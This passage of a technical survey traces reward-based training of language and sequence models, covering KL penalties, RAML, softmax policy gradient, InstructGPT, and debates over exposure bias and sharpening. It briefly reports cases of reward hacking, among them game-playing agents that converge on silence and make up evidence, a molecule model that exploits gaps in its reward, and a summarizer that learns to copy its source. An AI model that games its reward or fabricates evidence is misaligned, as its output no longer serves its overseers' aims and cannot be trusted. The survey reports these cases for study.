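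A KL penalty was meant to keep the discussion in English. When its weight was too low, the models produced random tokens after only a few rounds of training and stopped improving.

Another failure appeared when all the crewmates learned together. They sometimes settled on filling their turns with blank lines. The imposter kept talking, so the crewmates voted out whoever spoke and won nearly every game. A KL penalty may do little against such a convention, since the penalty is summed over the words in a message and a blank turn has hardly any. Sarkar and colleagues solved the problem by freezing one crewmate, as Lewis and colleagues had frozen the negotiating partner. The frozen crewmate kept talking, so silence no longer identified the crew.

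The models also began to use game commands in place of sentences during discussions, because reward training had made the commands more probable everywhere. The team countered this by adding a likelihood loss on the game's written descriptions of what each player sees next. This preserved the models' ability to use language without any human dialogues from the game, but it also led them to phrase their messages like those descriptions.

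The fully trained crewmates won twice as often as those trained only to win. They accused suspects by name and cited evidence in readable English, such as which room a player had just left, although they sometimes made the evidence up.

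## Replacing the mixture with a single objective

Researchers who added a likelihood loss to a reward loss had to choose a weight, and they used values from 0.0001 to 0.3 with little theory to guide them. Those who used likelihood only for a warm start avoided that choice, but reward training could then overwrite what the model had learned. From 2016, several groups looked for a single objective that would serve both aims. Some built the reward into likelihood training, while others subtracted a KL penalty from the reward.

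### Likelihood training on altered references

Likelihood training treats every output other than the reference as equally wrong. Norouzi, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Reward Augmented Maximum Likelihood for Neural Structured Prediction*, wanted near misses to count for something. Their method, RAML, replaces the reference with a randomly altered copy and then trains on that copy by ordinary likelihood. If $w$ is the reference, the program draws the altered sentence $y$ from

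$$q(y\mid w)=\frac{e^{\,r(y,w)/\tau}}{\sum_{y'}e^{\,r(y',w)/\tau}},\qquad L_{\text{RAML}}=-\sum_y q(y\mid w)\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$$

so sentences with a higher reward become training targets more often. The temperature $\tau$ sets how far the targets stray from the reference.

Suppose the reward is minus the number of changed words, and only three sentences are possible: the reference "police arrest three men after the robbery", the same sentence with "theft" in place of "robbery", and "police arrest two men after the theft". Their rewards are 0, −1 and −2. At a temperature of 0.85, the exponentiated rewards are 1, 0.31 and 0.10. Dividing each by their sum gives the middle row below.

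| Temperature | Reference | One word changed | Two words changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 0.00005 |
| 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.22 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.30 |

As the temperature approaches 0, the reference gets all the probability and RAML becomes maximum-likelihood training. As the temperature grows without limit, all sentences become equally likely and the reward has no effect.

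With a vocabulary of realistic size, a reference sentence has vastly more altered versions than exact copies. The program therefore first draws the number of changes to make, taking into account how many sentences are that many changes away from the reference, and then makes the changes at random. At the temperatures that worked best, the model rarely trained on an unaltered reference, which surprised the researchers.

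RAML needs no warm start. Its targets come from a fixed distribution around the human text, so they are useful even when the model's own output is random. It also avoids sampling from the model, a step that can double the time needed to compute a gradient.

Norouzi's team tested RAML on 36 million English–French sentence pairs. Average BLEU rose from 36.50 to 36.91 at a temperature of 0.85, and the other four temperatures gave between 36.57 and 36.80. Google's weighted mixture gained 0.97 BLEU on the same language pair, though with a larger model. RAML helped speech recognition more, cutting the share of wrongly identified speech sounds from 22.2% to 19.9%.

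The translation gain provides little evidence about training for BLEU, because the reward depended only on the number of substituted words. Replacing "robbery" with "banana" earned the same reward as replacing it with "theft". Norouzi and colleagues left sampling by BLEU for later work, so their result may mainly show that noisy targets help. Bengio's captioning model had also improved a little when it received random words as input.

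RAML is closely related to maximizing the model's expected reward plus $\tau$ times its entropy, since the best possible model under that objective is also $q$. That objective minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta\,\|\,q)$, while RAML minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)$. The two have the same solution if the model can match $q$ exactly. When it can't, as with real networks, RAML mostly penalizes the model for giving too little probability to sentences that are likely under $q$, while the other objective mostly penalizes it for giving too much probability to sentences that are unlikely under $q$.

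### Letting the model and the reward choose the words

RAML never trains a model on its own words, so it does little about exposure bias. Ding and Soricut (2017), in *Cold-Start Reinforcement Learning with Softmax Policy Gradient*, brought the model back into the sampling. They maximized

$$\log\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[e^{\,r(y)}\big]$$

whose gradient is the average of $\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)$ over sentences drawn from

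$$q(y)\propto p_\theta(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y)}$$

A sentence becomes a likely target if the model already finds it plausible and it scores well.

Sampling whole sentences from this distribution takes too much computation, so the program builds them word by word. It scores each word by how much it adds to an average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-3. These increments and the model's log-probabilities are on different scales, and the right balance varies from word to word. Ding and Soricut therefore choose at random, at each position, whether the word comes from the model or the reward.

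In one example, the reference is "a man is sitting in the park". The first three words, "a man is", are chosen using the reward. The fourth is drawn from the model and is "in", which skips "sitting". The fifth, "the", is again chosen using the reward, because it correctly continues "in". Scheduled sampling would have used the fifth reference word as the target, training the model to write "in in". Only the words chosen using the reward contribute to the loss, since the average gradient for words drawn from the model is zero.

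On news headlines, likelihood training reached a ROUGE-L of 35.2, RAML reached 36.4, and softmax policy gradient reached 37.8 with the model choosing 40% of the words. On image captions, their CIDEr scores were 0.94, 0.97 and 1.01, respectively. Ding and Soricut also penalized immediate repetition of a word in training and at test time, which may explain part of the gain if the baselines lacked that penalty.

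All these models started from random parameters, and the new method needed about as many steps as likelihood training, so a separate likelihood stage isn't always necessary. Plain REINFORCE without a baseline learned nothing useful from the same starting point and did not improve a model already trained with likelihood.

However, human text still guides the updates. Until the model chooses its first word, the reward always selects the next word of the reference, and if the reward selected every word, the method would be maximum-likelihood training. Minimum risk training could probably start cold for a similar reason. The cold start shows that a model can learn from references and rewards at the same time, but not that it can do without references. The method also can't use a reward such as a negotiation result, which gives no score to a half-finished sentence.

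### Three methods as settings of one formula

Tan, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Connecting the Dots Between MLE and RL for Sequence Prediction*, showed that these methods differ only in their settings. They introduce a helper distribution $q$, from which training takes its targets, and maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[R(y)]-\alpha\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,p_\theta)+\beta H(q)$$

where $H$ is entropy. Training alternates between two steps. With the model fixed, the best $q$ is

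$$q(y)\propto\exp\left\{\frac{\alpha\log p_\theta(y)+R(y)}{\alpha+\beta}\right\}$$

With $q$ fixed, the model trains by likelihood on samples from it.

| Method | Reward $R$ | $\alpha$ | $\beta$ | Resulting $q$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1 for the exact reference, −∞ otherwise | near 0 | 1 | The reference only |
| RAML | Task score | near 0 | $\tau$ | Proportional to $e^{R/\tau}$ |
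| Softmax policy gradient | Task score | 1 | 0 | Proportional to $p_\theta e^{R}$ |

Ordinary policy gradients and MIXER fit only "with moderate approximations". The connection is easiest to see when rewards are small. Then $e^R\approx1+R$, and the last row becomes $q\approx p_\theta\,(1+R-\bar R)$, where $\bar R$ is the expected reward. Since $\nabla\log p_\theta$ averages to zero over the model's own samples, the update is

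$$\sum_y p_\theta(y)\,\big(R(y)-\bar R\big)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y)$$

This is REINFORCE with the expected reward as its baseline.

In this view, likelihood training is reward training with an extremely strict reward. It is efficient because the only acceptable sample is already in the dataset, but the model never explores anything else. Further down the table, the model explores more widely, and good samples are harder to find.

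Tan and colleagues used the formula to design a curriculum that starts near likelihood and gradually increases the influence of the reward and the model. On German–English translation with a Transformer, the curriculum averaged 33.35 BLEU, compared with 31.99 for likelihood, 32.51 for RAML and 32.23 for self-critical training. On headlines, its ROUGE-1 of 36.72 was barely above the 36.59 of scheduled sampling. The best result therefore came from changing the settings on a schedule, much as MIXER had done. The formula made the choices easier to compare, but researchers still had to tune them.

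### A penalty for leaving a frozen model

Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, had a different complaint about MIXER and its contemporaries. Reward training overwrites the likelihood-trained model, which is acceptable only if the reward covers everything that matters. They kept a frozen copy $\pi_0$ of that model and trained a new one, $\pi$, to maximize

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r(y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

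an approach known as KL control. The optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) includes a short proof. Writing out the divergence between $\pi$ and $\pi^*$ and rearranging gives

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

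The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative, so $J$ is highest when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

For example, a frozen model might give an ordinary headline a probability of 0.6, a better one 0.39 and a string of fragments 0.01, with rewards of 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0. With $\beta=0.5$, the optimal probabilities are 0.49, 0.48 and 0.03. With $\beta=0.1$, they are 0.08, 0.38 and 0.54, so the fragments become the most likely output. The penalty discourages bad text, but a large enough reward can outweigh it.

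*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets the frozen model as a prior and the exponentiated reward as evidence, which makes $\pi^*$ the posterior. The formula also resembles the target of softmax policy gradient, except that the prior stays fixed. Repeatedly reweighting the *current* model by $e^r$ compounds the effect until only the highest-scoring outputs remain. A frozen prior is reweighted only once, so training has a fixed target distribution.

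Jaques and colleagues tested the idea on melodies and molecules, not on text. Their melody model had learned from 30,000 songs, but 63% of the notes it generated belonged to repetitions that went on too long. Rewards based on rules of composition cut this to almost zero, and listeners preferred the new melodies. A model trained on the rules alone drifted until the frozen model assigned its notes a probability of about 1 in 38, the same as choosing at random among the 38 options.

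The molecule model still exploited gaps in its reward by generating a single nitrogen atom over and over, or long chains of carbon, until the researchers added penalties for both. The share of valid molecules then rose from 30.3% to 35.8%, but their drug-likeness score fell from 0.68 to 0.42.

### Why the frozen model's probability isn't enough

A simpler idea is to add the frozen model's log-probability to the reward. This leaves out half of the penalty, because

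$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)]+H(\pi)$$

In the earlier example, 10% of people answer a question about their age with "I don't know" and 60 ages get 1.5% each. Here we ignore all other rewards, set $\beta$ to 1, and assume the frozen model has learned these proportions exactly.

| Behaviour | Average log-probability | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "I don't know" | −2.30 | 0 | −2.30 |
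| Answers in human proportions | −4.01 | 4.01 | 0 |

When the reward is log-probability alone, the model does best by always giving the stock reply. Adding an entropy term makes answering as people do the best strategy. The 2016 coherence reward for chat had no entropy term, which helps explain its bias toward dull replies.

Listeners in the melody experiment liked the version with only the log-probability as much as the best version with the full penalty. But the researchers put randomness back into the simpler version by sampling from its value estimates instead of always choosing the highest-valued note.

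### The KL penalty compared with a likelihood term

A weighted likelihood term and a KL penalty both tie a model to human language, but they test different text:

$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{w\sim\text{human}}\big[\log p_\theta(w\mid x)\big]}_{\text{likelihood term}}\qquad\qquad\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_\theta}\big[\log\pi_0(y\mid x)-\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]}_{\text{minus the KL penalty}}$$

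The likelihood term scores human text under the current model, while the penalty scores the current model's own text against the frozen model. The model in the earlier translation example wrote nonsense a tenth of the time. Suppose the frozen model matches human usage exactly and gives that nonsense a probability of $e^{-40}$. The table compares the model that writes nonsense with one that makes half of all human phrasings a million times rarer and uses the other half instead.

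| Change in the model | Rise in likelihood loss | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Nonsense in 10% of outputs | 0.1 | 3.7 |
| Half of human phrasings nearly abandoned | 6.6 | 0.7 |

The likelihood term preserves variety much better than the KL penalty does, so someone whose model keeps giving the same few replies has more reason to add likelihood. The KL penalty is much better at keeping out bad text.

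A likelihood term needs human text throughout training, while a KL penalty needs only prompts and the frozen model. But the penalty preserves the frozen model's faults along with its strengths. One version of *Sequence Tutor* multiplied the frozen model's probabilities directly into the new policy, and its melodies still contained runs of repeated notes.

### From GPT-2 to InstructGPT

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues applied KL control to a large pretrained language model, the 774-million-parameter GPT-2. They trained it much as Stiennon's team later trained its summarizer, but had people choose the best of four outputs instead of the better of two.

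The penalty kept the output varied and close to the kind of text the reward model had learned to judge. In the style experiments, people rated only how positive or descriptive a passage was, so the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic. Without it, the model wrote gibberish, even with a separate entropy bonus to encourage variety.

Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended with very different divergences from GPT-2. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore set a target divergence and had the program raise $\beta$ when the divergence was above the target and lower it when the divergence was below. Raters preferred continuations from the model trained with 5,000 human choices to the original model's in 86% to 88% of cases.

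However, the penalty could not correct for a poor reward. On news articles, the model learned to copy, taking 98% of its summary sentences directly from the article. Raters preferred these summaries to the human references 84% of the time, possibly because the instructions penalized inaccuracy and copying is quick to check. Copied sentences are fluent, so a penalty based on a frozen language model does little to discourage them.

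OpenAI's InstructGPT, described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), combined the KL penalty with a likelihood term. The base model was GPT-3, which the team first trained on human demonstrations and then on

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\left[r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{SFT}}(y\mid x)}\right]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\text{pretraining}}\big[\log\pi(z)\big]$$

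with $\beta=0.02$ and $\gamma=27.8$. Here $\pi_{\text{SFT}}$ is the frozen model after the demonstrations, and $z$ is text from GPT-3's original training data. Paulus's summarizer had trained on reference summaries for the task at hand, whereas this likelihood term used general text that had nothing to do with the customers' prompts.

The team added it because reward training had damaged other abilities. The scores below are for the largest model, which has 175 billion parameters, with no worked examples in the prompt.

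| Model | Reading comprehension (SQuAD, F1) | French–English translation (BLEU) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 64.3 | 38.9 |
| After demonstrations | 57.7 | 36.9 |
| Reward with KL penalty | 43.7 | 24.2 |
| Reward with KL penalty and pretraining text | 59.9 | 34.3 |

Raising the KL weight instead reduced the reward considerably and never fully restored reading comprehension. Using GPT-3 as the frozen model gave similar results. A likely reason is that the penalty applies only to the model's answers to prompts used in reward training, so abilities that those prompts don't exercise can decay without increasing the penalty. The pretraining text exercises some of those abilities directly.

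The likelihood term did not replace the penalty either. Even when training included the pretraining text, people gave poor ratings to models with a $\beta$ of 0 or 2, and the best values were around 0.01 to 0.02. Adding the pretraining text made little difference to which answers people preferred. The two terms therefore served different purposes, and the penalty method, which began as an alternative to the mixture, was used as part of one.

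The penalty may not need to be part of the objective. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) cites evidence that an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training at the same KL distance. At a given distance, the penalty can raise the score from the learned reward model without raising the true reward. The poor ratings at $\beta=0$ are consistent with this, since a long run without a penalty can move the model much further from its starting point.

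### What recent recipes keep

The penalty is still usual with learned rewards. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes a common implementation that gives the reward at the end of the answer and applies the penalty at every token.

Some researchers now update the frozen reference model during training, as DeepSeek did with R1. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) compares these resets with weakening the penalty. In theory, $i$ rounds of training with resets between them lead to $\pi_0e^{\,ir/\beta}$, the same optimum as a fixed reference with a penalty of $\beta/i$. In practice, the resets worked better, possibly because each round stays close to text that the reward model has already scored accurately.

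Practice varies more when a program can check the answer. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) calls the penalty a common addition in this setting, while *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) sets it to zero, arguing that it can do harm when the reward is exact. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) gives 0.04 as a typical weight and uses 1 only as a stress test.

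The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how different those weights are. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the optimum multiplies the frozen model's odds of being correct by $e^{1/\beta}$. If the frozen model solves a problem 20% of the time, a weight of 1 raises that to only about 40%. A weight of 0.04 multiplies the odds by 72 billion, so it hardly limits accuracy.

Without a penalty, a model that always gives the same correct solution gets the same reward as one that gives many. Even a tiny penalty makes the optimal model give correct solutions in the same relative proportions as the frozen model. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the penalty as a way to match a target distribution, and takes the natural target to be the frozen model with its wrong answers filtered out. No choice of $\beta$ makes that target usable in the usual KL direction, because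 the divergence is infinite for any model that can still make a mistake.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) also returns to the approach of RAML and softmax policy gradient, training a model by cross-entropy toward a target distribution. It compares this method with GRPO, the algorithm behind DeepSeek-R1. When the reward came only at the end and was rarely positive, GRPO needed a KL penalty to avoid collapse, while the new method did not. Those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty kept them close to a recent snapshot of themselves, so the result is more about stable training than human language. The experiments with pretrained models on school mathematics problems used a small KL penalty of 0.001 for both methods.

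## Whether the reward improved the text or only sharpened the model

Reward training raised BLEU in most of the translation experiments, but the gain over a well-tuned likelihood model was often less than one point, and Google's raters did not notice it. Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, argued that part of the gain may come from a side effect of training, which raises the probability of words the model already ranked highest. If they are right, the translation models learned very little from the reward term in a mixed objective.

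### Words that the model never samples

Reward training reinforces only what the model samples, and after a warm start the model mostly samples words that likelihood training made probable. A word with a probability of 0.001 has a 90% chance of never appearing in 100 samples.

The exact gradient also favors words that are already probable, which is why Bahdanau's actor could not recover words whose probability had fallen close to zero. Suppose a model gives a mediocre word a probability of 0.899, the right word 0.001 and a group of useless words 0.1, with rewards of 1, 2 and 0. The expected reward is 0.901. The gradient for a word's score is the word's probability times the difference between its reward and the expected reward. This is 0.899 × 0.099 ≈ 0.089 for the mediocre word and 0.001 × 1.099 ≈ 0.0011 for the right one, so the mediocre word's score rises 81 times as fast even though the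 right word earns twice the reward.

Choshen and colleagues simulated this with a single softmax over 30,715 word pieces, starting from the scores of a trained translation model. The reward was 2 for the right word, 1 for the ten words with the highest initial scores, and 0 for every other word. Even with a learning rate about a thousand times the usual one, REINFORCE made the right word the most probable within 100,000 steps only if the word started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability barely rose in a million steps, roughly the number in a real training run.

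Their real translation model already ranked the reference word first in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the others, it ranked that word fourth or lower. If reward training cannot promote words ranked that low, as the simulation suggests, it could correct at most about one context in six. This estimate counts every synonym of the reference word as an error. The simulation also leaves out the parameter sharing of a real network, which lets learning in one context help in another.

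### A reward of 1 for everything

The team then trained a German–English translator with REINFORCE and a reward based on BLEU, and its test score rose from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every sample the same reward of 1, the score rose to 30.72.

A constant reward of 1 with no baseline turns REINFORCE into likelihood training on the model's own samples. The updates cancel when averaged over all possible samples, but training visits most contexts only a few times, and the model usually samples its most probable word. Suppose three words have probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the learning rate is 1, which is unrealistically large but makes the changes easy to see. Sampling the first word adds 0.3 to its score and subtracts 0.2 and 0.1 from the others, which raises its probability to 0.79. Sampling it again raises the probability to 0.84. The chance of drawing the first word both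 times is 55%, and the model then becomes more certain whether or not the word is right. In the translator trained on BLEU, the average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

This account is incomplete, because greedy search takes the most probable word whether its probability is 0.7 or 0.84. Sharpening can change a greedy translation only if it also changes which word is most probable at some step. Choshen and colleagues found that some reference words moved from second place to first, with either reward. Perhaps strengthening a preference in one context changes which of two almost equally probable words ranks first in another, but they didn't test that.

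Their control experiment is also comparable only to training without a baseline. If every reward is 1, a baseline would also be 1, and the updates would vanish. MIXER, Google's translation system and the self-critical captioning models all used baselines. In the team's experiments, centring the reward on zero stopped the translation model from learning, which they took as further evidence that the reward was not responsible for the gain.

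### Translating unfamiliar text

The translator in these experiments had already been trained on the same corpus by maximum likelihood, so it had little left to learn from the reward. In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) tested whether the reward matters more when the text is unfamiliar. They used BLEU as the reward to train two German–English Transformers on TED talks. One had first learned from TED talks, and the other from the training data of a 2015 translation competition. The scores below use a beam size of five.

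| Training on TED talks after the warm start | Pretrained on TED talks | Pretrained on other text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| REINFORCE | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| REINFORCE, rewards rescaled to between −0.5 and 0.5 | 34.30 | 23.50 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Minimum risk training, five samples | 34.68 | 27.08 |

For the model new to TED talks, an informative reward raised BLEU by 2 to 7 points. With a constant reward, BLEU exactly matched the starting model's in every run, probably because the original checkpoint remained the best one. Lowering the learning rate produced a gain of only 0.09 points. The constant reward did more than double the average probability of the most likely word, so the model became much sharper without translating better.

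The results for the model already trained on TED talks are less decisive. The constant reward raised the top word's probability by only 1%, compared with 25% for ordinary REINFORCE. The constant-reward run therefore can't show whether sharpening helps on text similar to the model's training data, which is the case Choshen and colleagues had tested.

Rescaling and baselines both helped, because they allow negative multipliers. On the unfamiliar text, the baseline added almost two points. The 2018 study of Transformers had found almost no benefit from a baseline, but its reinforcement training used data the models had already been trained on. Minimum risk training did best, although Choshen and colleagues had proved that it doesn't always maximize the expected reward. In their counterexample, the best value of the model's one parameter is 0.25, but training settles near 0.295.

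Kiegeland and Kreutzer also varied exploration by dividing the scores by a temperature before the softmax. A temperature of 1.2, which flattens the probabilities, moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, so low-ranked words can rise. But BLEU on unfamiliar text was lower, at 21.58 compared with 23.82 at a temperature of 0.8. They attribute this to the model sampling too many bad translations when it explores on unfamiliar text.

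They concede that the reward adds little when the model has already trained on the same data, and that all these methods would fail from a random start. Ordinary likelihood training on the TED references reached 29.38, a better score than training with any of the rewards. Their case for reward training therefore applies to text that has no reference translations but for which someone can judge the model's translations.

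### How much a strong model gains

In *Classical Structured Prediction Losses for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, Edunov, Ott and colleagues (2017) showed that training on a reward improved a strong model much less than a weak one. They minimized the expected value of 1 − BLEU over a set of candidate translations, much as in minimum risk training. On German–English TED talks, this raised a weak recurrent model by 2.75 BLEU, from 23.93 to 26.68, but a much better convolutional model by only 0.61, from 32.23 to 32.84. The survey *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) also describes strong baselines as difficult to improve with rewards.

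They then compared ways of combining this sequence-level loss with likelihood, using five candidates per sentence.

| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Likelihood | 32.21 |
| Sequence-level loss only | 32.45 |
| Random choice of loss for each sentence | 32.61 |
| Likelihood only where the model has become worse at predicting the reference | 32.79 |
| Weighted sum, with 0.3 on likelihood | 32.85 |

The sequence-level loss alone gained 0.24 points, and the weighted sum gained 0.64. Repeated runs in a similar comparison varied by about 0.1, so the weighted sum probably does outperform the sequence-level loss alone, but the difference between the last two rows may not be real.

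The gain also depended on how confident the starting model was. The likelihood loss here used label smoothing, which reserves a little probability for words other than the reference and so keeps the model from becoming too certain. Starting from an unsmoothed model cut the gain to 0.33, which supports the argument that a sharply peaked model has less to learn from its own candidates.

Edunov's team did not run a constant-reward control, but their main experiments show that the choice of reward affected the model. Training on ROUGE-1 raised ROUGE-1 from 36.53 to 36.96 and lowered ROUGE-2 from 18.10 to 17.61. Training on ROUGE-2 raised ROUGE-2 to 18.32. Each version of ROUGE was highest in the model trained on it, which sharpening that ignores the reward can't explain. The unreadable summaries of 2017 are further evidence that the reward steers the model even where it doesn't improve the text,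 since a constant reward would not have favoured fragments that match the reference.

### What exposure bias costs

Reward training might also help because the model trains on prefixes it generated itself. How much this can help depends on how much exposure bias degrades the generated text.

*Exposure Bias versus Self-Recovery* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) compared how language models trained on Wikipedia continued human-written prefixes and model-generated ones. If errors accumulate, the models should do much better after human text, and the advantage should grow with the length of the prefix. The automatic scores differed by only about 1%, and the gap didn't grow as the prefix lengthened from 20 to 60 words. Human ratings of quality, on a scale from 0 to 5, differed by 0.02 to 0.04. Shuffling the words of a human prefix lowered BLEU by 6% to 10%, but the model recovered as it continued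 writing.

Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, came to the opposite conclusion. They had a small GPT-2 continue Wikipedia passages to as many as 512 tokens, and used a fine-tuned copy as a stand-in for the human writer. If the average error per step on human prefixes is $\epsilon$, the total error $R$ over $T$ steps satisfies

$$T\epsilon\le R\le T^2\epsilon$$

The lower bound is the case in which errors don't accumulate, and the upper bound is the worst case. The paper describes the measured growth as nearly quadratic, but the total stayed much closer to the lower bound. It exceeded that bound by 61% with greedy search and 70% with beam search, whereas the worst case over 500 steps would be 500 times the lower bound.

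The excess was 39% with ordinary sampling and 25% at a temperature of 1.2. All these figures come from the same trained model, so the damage depends heavily on the method of choosing words. This may explain part of the disagreement, because He's team mostly used sampling. Less accumulated error also came with less repetition, but greedy search may cause the repetition directly.

Wang and Sennrich (2020), in *On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation*, found that hallucination was much more common on text unlike the training data. They trained a German–English model on medical documents and tested it on other subjects. About 33% of its translations outside medicine were at least partly fluent but unrelated to the source. For example, it translated a Koran verse about not listening to those who deny the truth as "Do not drive or use machines." Minimum risk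 training reduced the share of such translations to 26% and raised BLEU from 11.2 to 12.0. On medical text, where only 1% of translations had this problem, BLEU was essentially unchanged.

They also measured the probabilities the model gave to correct translations and to random sentences. On text outside medicine, the likelihood model gave the correct translation a clearly higher probability only for the first few words. After a wrong start, its probabilities barely favored a return to the source. Minimum risk training widened the difference at later words. But it changes both the prefixes and the training signal, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from training on the model's own prefixes.

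The 2015 argument is also too pessimistic about long outputs from large language models. If every token independently had a 1% chance of ruining the answer, a 1,000-token answer would almost never be right. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) argues that errors aren't independent, because a Transformer can look back over its own output, and cites evidence that error rates sometimes fall later in a sequence.

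### Translation with learned metrics

Researchers now often replace BLEU with a learned quality score that doesn't need a reference translation. In *Reference-Free Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning for MT*, Garcia-Estrada, Escolano and Fonallosa (2026) used two such scores to train an encoder-decoder to translate from English into 13 languages. Translations into all 13 improved on chrF++, which measures overlap in short character sequences. For Traditional Chinese, where the smaller model gained 3.94 points, annotators preferred the new translations in 68% of cases and the old ones in 8%. They had no significant preference for Turkish, Bengali or Polish, where the gains were below two points.

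Excluding Traditional Chinese, languages that the model already translated well tended to gain more, with a rank correlation of +0.67 between starting score and gain. The paper, however, describes the gains as largest where the starting model was weakest. Traditional Chinese is unusual because the model confuses it with Simplified Chinese. The reward may mainly have taught the model to choose the right script, which it could already write.

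In *Mending the Holes*, Liu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) came closer to separating the possible causes. Their learned metric had serious gaps, such as giving a perfect score to output that repeated the source sentence. They added checks that the translation covered every source word and was in the right language. Reward training then raised the average BLEU of an eight-billion-parameter language model from 17.27 to 19.49.

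For comparison, they had the original model write 32 translations of each sentence, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained on it by maximum likelihood. This reached 18.82 BLEU, about 70% of the BLEU gain. The original model's samples therefore already contained much of the improvement, and the reward helped by identifying the better translations. On another learned metric, however, training on the selected samples gave only 36% of the gain.

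### The same dispute about reasoning models

Since 2025, researchers have asked whether rewards for correct answers give a language model new abilities or only make its existing ones more reliable. A common test counts how many problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that reward-trained models solve more problems than their base models when $k = 1$, but fewer when $k$ is large. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) matches the single-attempt results of reward training with no further training, by sampling from a sharpened version of the base model's distribution over whole answers.

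*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examines 29 school mathematics problems that a small model solved only after reward training. The base model could already solve all 29 within 64 attempts, and 23.5% of its single attempts succeeded. In another of the paper's experiments, training for 2,000 more steps after an apparent plateau raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, so results from short runs may understate what reward training can add.

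*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) gives a clearer example of new ability. A model that solved none of a family of artificial puzzles in 128 attempts each reached 100% after staged reward training. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that such abilities emerge when training makes the separate steps of a problem more reliable. If a solution needs five steps and the model gets each right 20% of the time, it solves the whole problem about once in 3,000 attempts. At 90% per step, it succeeds 59% of the time.

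Random rewards are a modern counterpart to the constant reward of 2019. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews experiments in which they raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a mathematics test by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. The effect was small or negative for Llama and OLMo2 models. One explanation is that Qwen's training data included the test, since the model could reconstruct 54.6% of the problems from their first 60%, while a Llama model managed 3.8%. Another is that the training algorithm's limit on large updates amplifies the model's existing tendencies. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that such random-reward updates mainly change the model's entropy, which resembles the sharpening in translation.

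### An experiment to separate the explanations

To find out whether a reward improves text or only sharpens the model, researchers could train two copies of the same warm-started translator on sentences it has not seen. One copy would receive the real rewards, and the other would have its rewards shuffled at random among its translations of each source sentence. Unlike using a constant reward, shuffling keeps the average and spread of the rewards, so a baseline still works, but removes the information about which translation was better.

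Bilingual judges would then compare translations from the two copies at checkpoints with equal entropy, without knowing which copy produced which. If the shuffled rewards worked as well as the real ones, sharpening would be enough to explain the gain, but if the real rewards produced better translations, the information in them must have helped. Training both copies with and without a likelihood term would also show whether that term helps the model use the reward or only limits the sharpening.

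To test for new ability, researchers need problems that the starting model fails in thousands of attempts and that are too recent to be in its training data. They would also have to measure how well the starting model does on each step separately, to distinguish a new method from a more reliable combination of old ones.
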